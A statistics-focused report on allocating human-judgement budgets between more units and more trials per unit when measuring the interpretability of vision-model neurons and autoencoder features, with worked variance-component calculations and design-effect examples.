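# How to split a fixed budget of human judgements between more units and more trials per unit when measuring interpretability

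## What is measured and what the budget buys

Interpretability research studies which internal parts of a neural network respond to which inputs, and whether a person can make sense of the pattern. One way to measure how well people understand a part is to show them examples of inputs that make it respond, then ask them to predict how it will respond to a new one. Each such judgement costs money, so a research team with a fixed budget must trade the number of parts it asks about (breadth) against the number of questions it asks about each part (depth).

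### Units, and why people judge them

A unit is the part of a network being tested. In a network that classifies photographs, the simplest unit is a neuron, which outputs a number, its activation, for every image. The neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Convolutional networks slide a small filter across the image, and that filter's outputs at all positions form a channel. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) treats a whole channel as one unit and averages its neurons' activations.

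Many neurons and channels fire for several unrelated things, which makes them hard to explain. Newer work often tests features from a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is a feature, which researchers hope stands for a single concept. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence for this inconclusive so far. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the dictionary is not unique, so retraining the autoencoder may change some of the features. The word "unit" covers neurons, channels and features.

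Automated scoring is cheaper than human judgement. A language model writes a description of a unit, a model then uses the description to predict where the unit will fire, and the score reflects how well the predictions match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of one such system, EleutherAI's Delphi, at roughly 1/150 of the cost of OpenAI's original method. However, it is hard to know what an automated score measures. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard metrics for image features with one another and with an automated score that they had checked in a user study, and found no correlation in either comparison. Measuring whether people can understand a unit still requires human judgements at some point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as how many more correct predictions people make about a model with the explanation than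 without it.

### One trial of the two-choice task

The task comes from a laboratory study by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and compared nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

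The rater sees twenty images. Nine reference images on the right make the unit fire strongly, and nine on the left drive its activation as low as possible. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle, one from the strong end of the unit's range and one from the weak end. The rater picks the one that belongs with the right-hand set by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records confidence. A coloured frame then shows whether the answer was correct. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay raters that the right-hand images were "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another favourite.

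A rater who learns nothing from the references gets half the trials right on average, so the guess rate is 0.5. In the first laboratory experiment, raters were right on 92% of trials when the references were natural photographs and 82% when the references were synthetic images optimised to excite the unit.

The eighteen references and two queries in one trial make up an image set, and a unit can have many sets. Zimmermann and colleagues used ten sets per unit and showed each to three raters, which gives 30 responses per unit. In this report a trial is one question about one unit to one rater, although their appendix uses "trial" for the image set. They ranked photographs by activation, divided the top of the ranking into nine bands and drew one reference from each band for each set, so that no set had systematically weaker examples than another.

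The score depends on how hard the researchers make the question. In the standard version, the query images come from the extremes of the unit's activation range. When the same team instead took them from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply.

The guess rate can also exceed 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Raters still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%. They beat chance by elimination. If the weak references include corn, for example, the query image containing corn is probably the wrong one, whatever the unit responds to. Because this advantage differs between models, their raw accuracies are not quite on the same scale. ResNet-50 led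 ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but the order reverses when each model is compared with its own baseline.

### One trial of the click task

The same team designed a task in which the rater clicks on the spot in a new photograph where a feature should fire, so there is no wrong option to eliminate. Above it, the screen shows a synthetic image that excites the feature, nine photographs that make it fire strongly, and a heatmap for each of the nine showing where in the picture it fires.

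To score the click, the researchers compute a heatmap for the new photograph as well and look up its value at that spot. Let p be the share of pixels in the heatmap with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score s is then:

- s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m
- s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If a feature fires in one small region and 80% of the pixels lie below the mean, then m = 0.8. A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875, and a click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. Without the correction, the clicks would score 0.95 and 0.40, and the same percentile would mean different things for a feature that fires in one spot and one that fires over half the picture.

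Colin and colleagues describe a score of 0.5 as chance, which they define as the score for clicking a pixel of exactly average activation. A rater clicking at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, assuming every pixel is equally likely to be clicked and no two pixels tie. That is 0.35 for the feature above, and 0.5 only when m is 0.5. This result is calculated from the published formula and ignores real guessers' tendency to favour the middle of a picture. Under the published definition, a score of 0.5 means the same thing for every feature, but a model score slightly above 0.5 should not be read as "barely better than guessing".

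### From responses to scores

A unit score is the average result over one unit's trials. In the two-choice task, that is the proportion correct, so 24 right answers out of 30 give 0.80. A rater who knew the answer in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest would also average 0.80, with 0.20 of that coming from correct guesses. In the click task, the unit score is the average click score.

The model score is the average of the unit scores, and researchers take it as an estimate for all units of the model. (Colin and colleagues report medians in their main results because their scores are far from normally distributed.) Which units the score represents depends on how a study picks them. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, so a unit in a small layer was more likely to be picked than one in a large layer. Colin and colleagues took the three features that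 mattered most to the model's classification of each of 559 photographs. Their score therefore describes features that are important to the model's classifications, and the other features in the dictionary might score differently.

The rest of this report uses the terms variance and standard deviation. In a toy network with five units whose true scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the average score is 0.8. The variance is the mean of the scores' squared distances from that average, which is 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.14, and can be read as a typical distance from the average.

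The five units are the population, meaning everything the model score should describe. A team that can measure only two of them takes a sample. It reports 0.65 if it happens to draw the lowest two and 0.95 if it draws the highest two, and it can't tell from its own data which kind of draw it got. If the team could repeat the whole study many times, with fresh units, images and raters each time, the standard deviation of the resulting estimates would be the standard error. In practice, researchers estimate the standard error from the one data set they have. Borowski and colleagues report 82 ± 4%, where the 4 is two standard errors.

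A larger study shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the variance between units, which is a property of the network. The answers about a single unit are also a sample. If raters would get a unit right 80% of the time in the long run, they might easily answer 22 or 26 of 30 trials correctly.

### Why not test every unit?

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, the smallest of their nine models, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars. This assumes their usual number of responses per unit.

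Rater pay would make up about 14,600 dollars of the estimate, since 7,000 units with 30 responses each require 210,000 responses, and each rater earned 2.79 dollars for 40 real trials. Platform fees and unusable data presumably account for the rest. Across the whole study, only 76,000 of 133,310 responses passed the quality checks.

Most of that cost comes from collecting 30 responses per unit. One response per unit would cost a thirtieth as much, about 830 dollars if costs scale with the number of responses, which many research groups could afford. A complete test of GoogLeNet is therefore out of reach only if every unit needs its own careful measurement. Larger studies can still be too expensive at one response per unit, because comparing nine models multiplies the cost, as does testing both natural and synthetic references. The number of units can also be large. For most of their models,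 Colin and colleagues' autoencoders produced 7,680 features from a single layer.

### Three ways to spend 2,520 trials

For each model and each type of reference image, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 2,520 usable responses from 63 raters, who did 40 trials each and were paid about $176 in total. These responses covered 84 units, with 30 responses per unit. The same number could have covered 252 units with 10 responses each, or 2,520 units with one each. The shares and score values below are simple arithmetic and treat GoogLeNet's 7,000 units as the population.

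| Units | Trials per unit | Share of GoogLeNet's units | Possible values of a two-choice unit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 1.2% | 31 |
| 252 | 10 | 3.6% | 11 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 36% | 2 (right or wrong) |

With 84 units, each unit's score is based on enough answers to tell an easy unit from a hard one. The average across units is uncertain because another random 84 could have a noticeably different one, and asking more questions about the original 84 would not reduce this uncertainty.

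With 2,520 units and one trial each, a few unusual units hardly change the model score, but no unit gets a reliable score of its own. A wrong answer might come from an obscure unit, a misleading image set, a tired rater or chance, and the team can't tell which from a single response. The team also can't tell how much the units differ from one another, because the responses mix real differences with noise.

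The middle design, 252 units with ten trials each, compromises between the number of units and the number of trials per unit. Ten answers are probably enough to flag units that nearly everybody gets right or on which raters do no better than guessing, but they are not enough to rank two middling units reliably.

All three designs take the same resources only if adding a unit requires nothing beyond its trials. This is nearly true with natural photographs, but synthetic references take computing time to generate. Zimmermann and colleagues needed between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card for a single batch of images, and their search for good settings required several batches per unit.

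Which uncertainty a team can accept depends on what it wants to know. A team ranking models needs good model scores, while a team training an automatic measure to imitate human judgement needs good unit scores to use as labels. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted both. They chose 84 units and 30 trials using a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Colin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models, and after a small pilot they used their budget to test more features.

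## Where the noise in an interpretability score comes from

The standard error of a model score comes from four sources of noise, and different kinds of spending reduce them.

### Four sources of noise

Units differ in how easy they are to understand. One may fire only for dog snouts, while another fires for a mixture that nobody can name. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units of the same model differed considerably, although the models' averages were close.

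Image sets for the same unit also differ in difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires for feathers. Most of its strongest photographs probably show birds, so a rater can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. If a set includes a feathered hat, it becomes much clearer that the unit responds to feathers. They used several sets per unit so that a single unusually easy or hard set would not determine the unit's score.

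Raters differ in skill and attention. Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. They then excluded anyone who failed more than one of five obvious test questions, finished in under 135 seconds or chose the same position in more than 90% of trials. Screening removes careless raters, but those who remain still differ in skill. It also means the score describes only the understanding of experienced, attentive crowd workers.

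Finally, a single answer is partly luck, since a rater with an 80% chance of being right on a trial will still be wrong one time in five. An answer that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 here. The standard deviation is therefore 0.4, which is large compared with any plausible difference between two models. This source of noise also includes effects specific to one rater on one unit, such as a birdwatcher's advantage on the feather unit.

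### How the sources add up

Each source of noise has its own variance, called a variance component: σ_u² for units, σ_s² for image sets of the same unit, σ_r² for raters and σ_e² for individual responses. Suppose a study tests n units with m image sets each, collects r responses per set, and divides the work equally among R raters.

An average of k independent draws has 1/k of the variance of a single draw. The model score averages over n units, n × m image sets, n × m × r responses and R raters, so:

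- variance of the model score = σ_u²/n + σ_s²/(nm) + σ_e²/(nmr) + σ_r²/R

The standard error is the square root of this sum. The formula assumes that the tested units are a small share of the model's units. If a team tests a large share of them, the unit term is smaller than σ_u²/n, and it is zero if the team tests them all. If some raters do far more trials than others, the rater term is larger than σ_r²/R.

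An example with invented variance components shows how each use of the budget affects the noise. Suppose units have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, image sets 10 and raters 5. If raters are right on 80% of trials overall, a single answer has a total variance of 1,600 squared points, which leaves 1,375 for σ_e². The table applies these components to the design of Zimmermann and colleagues, which has 84 units, ten image sets per unit, three responses per set and 63 raters. The four terms are in squared percentage points and the standard error is in percentage points.

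| Design | Unit term | Image-set term | Response term | Rater term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Twice the units, same raters | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Twice the image sets per unit, same raters | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Twice the responses per set, same raters | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| Same number of responses, twice the raters | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.43 |

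Adding new units reduces every noise term except the rater term. Adding new image sets for the same units does not reduce the unit term, and collecting more responses to the same image sets reduces only the response term.

The rater term falls only when more people take part. If five colleagues do all the judging, then under the same assumptions their rater term is 25/5 = 5 squared points, so the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points even if they judge every unit in the network. Adding units doesn't reduce this term because if those five are unusually good at the task, they will be unusually good on the added units too.

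Crowd studies mostly avoid this problem because they limit how many trials each person does. If each rater does 40 trials, the number of raters, R, is the total number of trials divided by 40. The rater term then depends on the size of the budget but not on how the team divides it between units and trials per unit, so it doesn't affect the optimal split.

### Samples of people and samples of units

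Psychologists have used generalizability theory for decades to deal with several sources of noise at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for psychological and educational measurement, and Robert Brennan later extended it. Researchers first decide which conditions of a measurement could have been different, then estimate how much each one contributes to the variation in scores. What counts as noise depends on the intended conclusion. The formula includes the unit term if a team wants to describe the whole model, but not if it wants to describe only the 84 units it tested.

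Many experimenters have treated their participants, but not their stimuli, as a random sample. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes studies in which participants respond to words or faces and the researchers average over the words or faces before testing for a difference. The result may then hold only for those words or faces, and they find too many differences that would not appear with new ones. Researchers make the same mistake in an interpretability study if they average each rater's scores over all units and then compare two models across raters.

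Adding participants can't make up for having too few items. Judd and colleagues consider a comparison of two conditions in which each item belongs to one condition, much as each unit belongs to one model. If there are eight items in total and differences between items account for 30% of the variance of single responses, their formula gives a standard error of the difference between conditions of at least 0.39 standard deviations of a single response, even with unlimited participants. With 32 items, the minimum is 0.19. A study with eight items could therefore easily miss a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call medium-sized.

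The same reasoning applies to replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them than in the original study. A team that repeats an interpretability experiment with the original units and new raters will probably get a similar score but will learn little about the model's other units.

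Precision also depends on who judges what. Two factors are crossed if every level of one is paired with every level of the other, as when every rater judges every unit. One factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. Image sets are nested in units because a set made for one unit can't be used for another. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, raters and units were partly crossed, because each rater saw only 40 of the 84 units, once each.

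Raters can also be crossed with models (the same people judge every model) or nested in them (each model has its own raters). Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot in which the same people judged units from two models. A person who is generally good at the task raises both scores, so that effect cancels in the difference between them. The only rater noise left comes from people being better at judging one model than the other. In the main study, workers could take part only once, so each model had its own raters and the rater term counted twice in a comparison of two models. With the components assumed above, the standard error of a difference between two models is 2.1 points with separate raters and 1.9 points with shared raters who do 40 trials for each model.

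Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much it matters to track which ratings came from the same person. They used safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people, to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the human raters and a model whose answers were partly scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account. In a second data set, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, taking raters into account increased the number of ratings needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 from 500 to 2,500. People disagree about what is unsafe or toxic,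 whereas the two-choice task has a right answer, so rater differences are probably smaller in interpretability studies.

### Estimating the components by hand

A team can estimate the components it needs for the formula from a pilot study. The classic method is analysis of variance, which splits the total variation in a data set into parts. The invented pilot below has click scores for three units, with two image sets per unit and two responses per set. Each of the twelve responses came from a different person, so the response noise includes differences between raters.

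| Unit | Image set | Responses | Set average | Unit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A | A2 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | B1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | B2 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | C1 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | C2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For each level, the team computes a mean square by adding up the squared distances from the average and dividing by the degrees of freedom, the number of distances that are free to vary.

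- Responses: every response lies 0.1 from its set average, so the sum is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. Twelve responses minus six set averages leave 6 degrees of freedom, and the mean square is 0.02.
- Image sets: every set average lies 0.1 from its unit average and represents two responses, so the sum is 6 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.12. Six sets minus three unit averages leave 3 degrees of freedom, and the mean square is 0.04.
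- Units: the unit averages lie 0.2, 0 and 0.2 from the overall average of 0.6 and represent four responses each, so the sum is 4 × (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.32. Three units minus one overall average leave 2 degrees of freedom, and the mean square is 0.16.

The mean squares are not yet the components, because noise from the lower levels inflates the higher ones. Even if all units were equally easy, their averages would differ because of the image sets and responses that went into them. On average, the mean square for responses equals σ_e², the one for image sets equals σ_e² + 2σ_s², and the one for units equals σ_e² + 2σ_s² + 4σ_u². Working upwards gives:

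- σ_e² = 0.02
- σ_s² = (0.04 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.01
- σ_u² = (0.16 − 0.04) / 4 = 0.03

The variance of the model score is then 0.03/3 + 0.01/6 + 0.02/12 = 0.0133, and the standard error is 0.115. A team that treated the twelve responses as independent would calculate 0.065, a little over half the correct value.

When units share no raters, a team can calculate the error bar of a finished study from the unit averages alone. Here the averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 have a sample variance of 0.04 (the sum of squared distances from their mean, divided by 2), and dividing that by the three units again gives 0.0133, the variance of the overall average. The team needs the separate variance components to predict the error bar of a study with different numbers of units, sets or responses.

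Three units are far too few for a real pilot. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of a mean square is √(2/d), where d is its degrees of freedom. This error is 100% for three units and 16% for eighty. In a small pilot, the estimate of a variance component can be negative, and researchers usually set it to zero.

### Why a pilot needs repetition

Suppose a team asks one two-choice question about each of many units, and raters get 80% right. Every unit might have a true score of 0.8, or raters might understand 60% of the units perfectly and guess on the other 40%, which also gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The team can't tell these two cases apart with only one answer per unit.

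A second trial per unit distinguishes the uniform case from the mixed one. If every unit has a score of 0.8, both answers are right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of units. In the mixed case, both are right for 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. The difference of 0.06 equals the variance between units in the mixed case, since the uniform case has none.

The two trials should use different image sets and different raters. If they share an image set, an easy set makes both answers more likely to be right, so the unit looks easier than it is. Estimating the image-set component as well requires at least two responses to some of the sets, because one response per set isn't enough to distinguish a misleading set from an unlucky click. The online tutorial *Mixed effects* makes the same point about psychology experiments, where an item's variance can't be separated from residual error without repeated measures of that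 item.

### Estimating the components with a mixed model

Hand calculation works when every unit has the same number of sets and every set the same number of responses. Real data have gaps, and raters overlap in irregular ways. Researchers then use a mixed model, a regression that estimates fixed quantities, such as the overall average, together with the variances of random effects such as units and raters. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, the model for an interpretability study is:

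`score ~ 1 + (1 | unit/set) + (1 | rater)`

The first 1 is the overall average, which is the model score. The term with the slash gives each unit its own deviation from that average and each image set its own deviation within its unit. The last term gives each rater a deviation, and the residual variance is σ_e². The data file needs one row per response, with labels for the unit, the image set and the rater. Pandita and colleagues point out that public data sets often lack rater labels, which makes σ_r² impossible to estimate.

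The labels must match the design. Judd and colleagues found published analyses that treated items as nested in participants although every participant had responded to the same items. The software fits such a model without a warning, but the analysis then leaves out the differences between items and produces too many false positives.

Statisticians usually recommend a logistic mixed model for right-or-wrong answers, but its variance components are on the log-odds scale, so they can't be used directly in the formula above. An ordinary mixed model fitted to answers coded as 0 and 1 gives components on the right scale and is usually good enough for planning.

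The blog post *planning for precision* (2017) combines mixed models with generalizability theory for this kind of planning. It modifies Jake Westfall's power calculator to predict the precision of an estimate instead of the chance of detecting a difference.

### Bias, which more data does not remove

Noise varies from one repetition of a study to the next, so it averages out as the study grows, whereas bias shifts every repetition in the same direction. None of the four terms includes bias, and if a study is biased, a larger budget only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

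The two-choice task has such a bias. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, raters beat chance by elimination even when the reference images were uninformative, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. They chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people, 51.3% to 55.9%). Both intervals are calculated as if all trials were independent, so they are probably too narrow, but the ResNet-50 result is too far from 50% for that to matter. Testing more units would not lower the 60%, because raters can rule out the wrong picture for new units as well.

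Subtracting these baselines from the published scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 leaves 23 and about 26 points, which reverses the models' order. This reversal is less certain than the bias itself. The new gap of 3.4 points combines four measured scores, two of them rounded to whole percentages. Even if every response were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.9 points, assuming 2,520 responses behind each published score, so the gap is less than two standard errors from zero.

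The models' order also depends on the method of correction. Subtraction ignores that a model with a higher baseline has less room above it. If raters instead either understand a trial or fall back on elimination, which succeeds at the baseline rate, the share of trials they understand is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). This share is nearly the same for ResNet-50 (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 (56.9%). The control experiment gives good reason to distrust ResNet-50's original lead, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

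The click task may also be biased, because its scores depend on the method that produces the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored their raters' clicks with heatmaps from a second method, all six models' scores fell by between 6 and 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. Both analyses used the same clicks, so the changes can't come from a different draw of units, images or raters. This check required no new judgements, whereas the control experiment for the two-choice task took 4,320 trials, more than Zimmermann and colleagues used to score a model with natural photographs.

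## Calculating the split for a model score

If every trial on a unit uses a new image set and a new rater, the four sources of noise reduce to two levels. Differences between units still have variance σ_u². Everything that varies between trials on the same unit (the image set, the rater and luck) goes into one within-unit variance, σ_w². For a study with n units and k trials per unit:

- variance of the model score = σ_u²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

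### Why one trial per unit is best when extra units are free

Suppose a team can afford T trials in total, and adding a unit costs nothing beyond its trials. The number of units is then n = T/k, and substituting this into the formula gives:

- variance of the model score = (kσ_u² + σ_w²)/T

Only the first term contains k, and it grows with k whenever units differ, so the variance is smallest with one trial per unit (k = 1). If units don't differ, σ_u² is zero and every split gives the same variance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) contains the same proof for a budget of language model responses divided among prompts.

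A second trial on the same unit averages out within-unit noise just as well as a first trial on a new unit, but only the trial on a new unit also averages out differences between units.

The proof assumes that some units are still untested. Once every unit in the model has had one trial, the team can only add trials to units it has already tested. The proof also applies only to the model score, not to the scores of single units.

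Studies of other human judgements mostly agree with the proof. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated repeated studies from existing ratings and found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated labelling budgets and found that, in all 15 settings, spreading labels evenly over items beat concentrating them, significantly in 14. Its aim was to predict how a panel of people would label each item, which is not quite the same as estimating an average. The exception is *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which found that as many as 100 responses per item could be the better use of a fixed budget for reproducible significance tests.

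### The design effect

A single response has a total variance of σ² = σ_u² + σ_w². The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_u²/σ², is the share of this variance that comes from differences between units. Replacing σ_u² with ρσ² and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)σ² turns the formula into:

- variance of the model score = (σ²/T) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The first factor, σ²/T, is the variance the team would get from T trials on T different units. The second factor is the design effect, which measures how much the variance grows because several trials share a unit. If ρ is 0.09 and each unit gets 30 trials, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.09 = 3.61. So 2,520 such trials estimate the model score only as precisely as 2,520/3.61 ≈ 698 trials on separate units.

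Survey statisticians use the same factor for interviews with several people from one neighbourhood. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, also run the calculation backwards to get ρ from finished surveys:

- ρ = (design effect − 1)/(k − 1)

This works for any study that reports both a correct standard error and one that treats all responses as independent, because the design effect is the square of their ratio. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives both for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the design effect is about 3.5 and ρ is about 0.28.

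*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark whose problems are variants of a limited number of templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from ten. Error bars that ignored the templates were equally narrow in both cases, so they missed the true score far more often with ten templates.

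The simple design effect underestimated this increase, predicting a standard deviation 2.77 times as large when the measured ratio was 3.52. This is probably because the benchmark has only about 100 templates. A plan that uses all of them has no noise from the choice of templates, but the simple formula assumes it does. A more detailed formula in the same paper predicted 3.49. This problem affects interpretability studies only if they test a large share of a model's units.

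### Five ways to spend 2,520 trials

The budget of Zimmermann and colleagues for one model and one type of reference image makes a useful example. Assume that raters are right on 80% of trials on average, and that the true unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.12. The other quantities follow from these two assumptions:

- σ² = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- σ_u² = 0.12² = 0.0144
- σ_w² = 0.16 − 0.0144 = 0.1456
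- ρ = 0.0144/0.16 = 0.09

With 84 units and 30 trials each, the variance of the model score is 0.0144/84 + 0.1456/2,520 = 0.000229, so the standard error is 0.0151, or 1.51 percentage points. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for other splits and for a smaller and a larger spread between units.

| Units | Trials per unit | Standard error if units differ by 6 points | By 12 points | By 18 points |
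|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84 | 1.35 | 2.32 | 3.36 |
| 84 | 30 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| 252 | 10 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| 840 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the middle case, spreading the same number of trials over 2,520 units instead of 84 nearly halves the standard error. A team that only wanted the precision of the 84-unit design could get it from 698 units with one trial each, using 28% of the trials. Adding trials to the original 84 units would help much less. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error would be 0.12/√84, or 1.31 points, which is higher than with 252 units and ten trials each.

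Most of the gain from adding units comes early. Tripling the number of units from 84 to 252 cuts the standard error by 0.44 points, while tripling it from 840 to 2,520 cuts it by only 0.07. By then, nearly all the remaining noise is within units. That noise depends on the total number of trials, so no split can bring the standard error below 0.76 points.

The spread between units determines how much the split matters. If the spread is only 6 points, the standard error is about 29% larger with 84 units than with 2,520. If the spread is 18 points, it is 2.6 times as large. The last row is the same in all three cases because a right-or-wrong answer with an average of 0.8 has a variance of 0.16, regardless of how much of that variance comes from differences between units. A team can replace the assumed spread with an estimate from the individual responses that Zimmermann and colleagues published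 for all 767 units in their study.

The table leaves out three complications, none of which changes the order of the designs:

- **Shared raters.** With 63 raters who differ by 5 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error rises from 1.51 to 1.64 points for 84 units and from 0.80 to 1.01 for 2,520. Breadth still wins, but by less.
- **Shared image sets.** If sets differ by 10 points, showing each one to three raters, as the real study did, raises the figure for 84 units from 1.51 to 1.54.
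- **Limited number of units.** A sample of 2,520 covers 36% of GoogLeNet's units, which lowers the last figure in the middle column from 0.80 to 0.78.

### When the number of questions is fixed

People who test language models face a similar choice between asking more questions and sampling more answers to each one. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

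- variance = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K)/n

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, so Var(x) measures how much questions differ in difficulty and corresponds to σ_u². E[σ_i²] is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question and corresponds to σ_w². *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance.

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6. Compared with taking one answer per question, taking two reduces the variance by a third and taking four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are taken.

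Miller therefore recommends repeated answers. This is consistent with the proof that one trial per unit is best, because the proof assumes a fixed budget, while Miller keeps the number of questions constant and increases the budget to collect the repeated answers. If a team instead keeps the budget fixed and halves the number of questions to get a second answer to each, the variance in the same example rises by a third.

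Miller's advice suits a benchmark with a fixed set of questions and a model that can cheaply answer them again. He suggests increasing K until E[σ_i²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). In the interpretability example, σ_w² is ten times σ_u², so this rule would require far more than ten trials per unit. That would be a poor use of money while thousands of units remain untested.

If a test's answer is a single token (a word or part of a word), researchers can also read a language model's probability of giving the right answer directly, which they can't do with human raters. This removes the noise from repeated answers.

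### Adding a cost per unit

Between free units and a fixed list of questions lies the case where new units are available at a price. Let c_u be the cost of preparing a unit and c_t the cost of a trial. A study with n units and k trials per unit then costs C = n(c_u + kc_t). Solving for n and substituting it into the variance formula gives:

- variance of the model score = (σ_u² + σ_w²/k) × (c_u + kc_t)/C

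Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, and only two of them contain k. The term kσ_u²c_t grows with k, because money spent on depth leaves less for new units. The term σ_w²c_u/k shrinks, because more trials per unit make better use of each unit's preparation cost. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to k to zero:

- σ_u²c_t − σ_w²c_u/k² = 0

Solving for k gives the best number of trials per unit:

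- k* = √((c_u/c_t) × (σ_w²/σ_u²))

A team should run more trials per unit when adding a unit uses a lot of the budget or when trials are noisy, and test more units when the units differ widely. If k* is below 1, the team should use one trial per unit. Because k* doesn't depend on the total budget C, a team whose budget doubles should test twice as many units with the same number of trials each.

Survey researchers have used this result for decades. Cohen, in *Sample Size Considerations for Multilevel Surveys*, credits it to a 1953 textbook by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow. Aliaga and Ren take their version from Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977). In a household survey, c_u is the cost of travelling to a neighbourhood and listing its households before any interviews. In Cambodia, this cost about ten times as much as one interview. With a ρ of 0.025 for contraceptive use, Aliaga and Ren calculated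 an optimum of 20 women per neighbourhood.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the formula to tests of code written by language models, where new problems cost money because someone has to write and verify them. The variance between repeated answers to one problem was only 0.28 times the variance between problems, so k* exceeds 1 only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generated answer. In the interpretability example, the same ratio is 0.1456/0.0144 = 10.1, so k* exceeds 1 once preparing a unit costs about a tenth as much as a trial. Because trials come in whole numbers, two per unit are better than one only when preparing a unit costs at least about a fifth as much as a trial.

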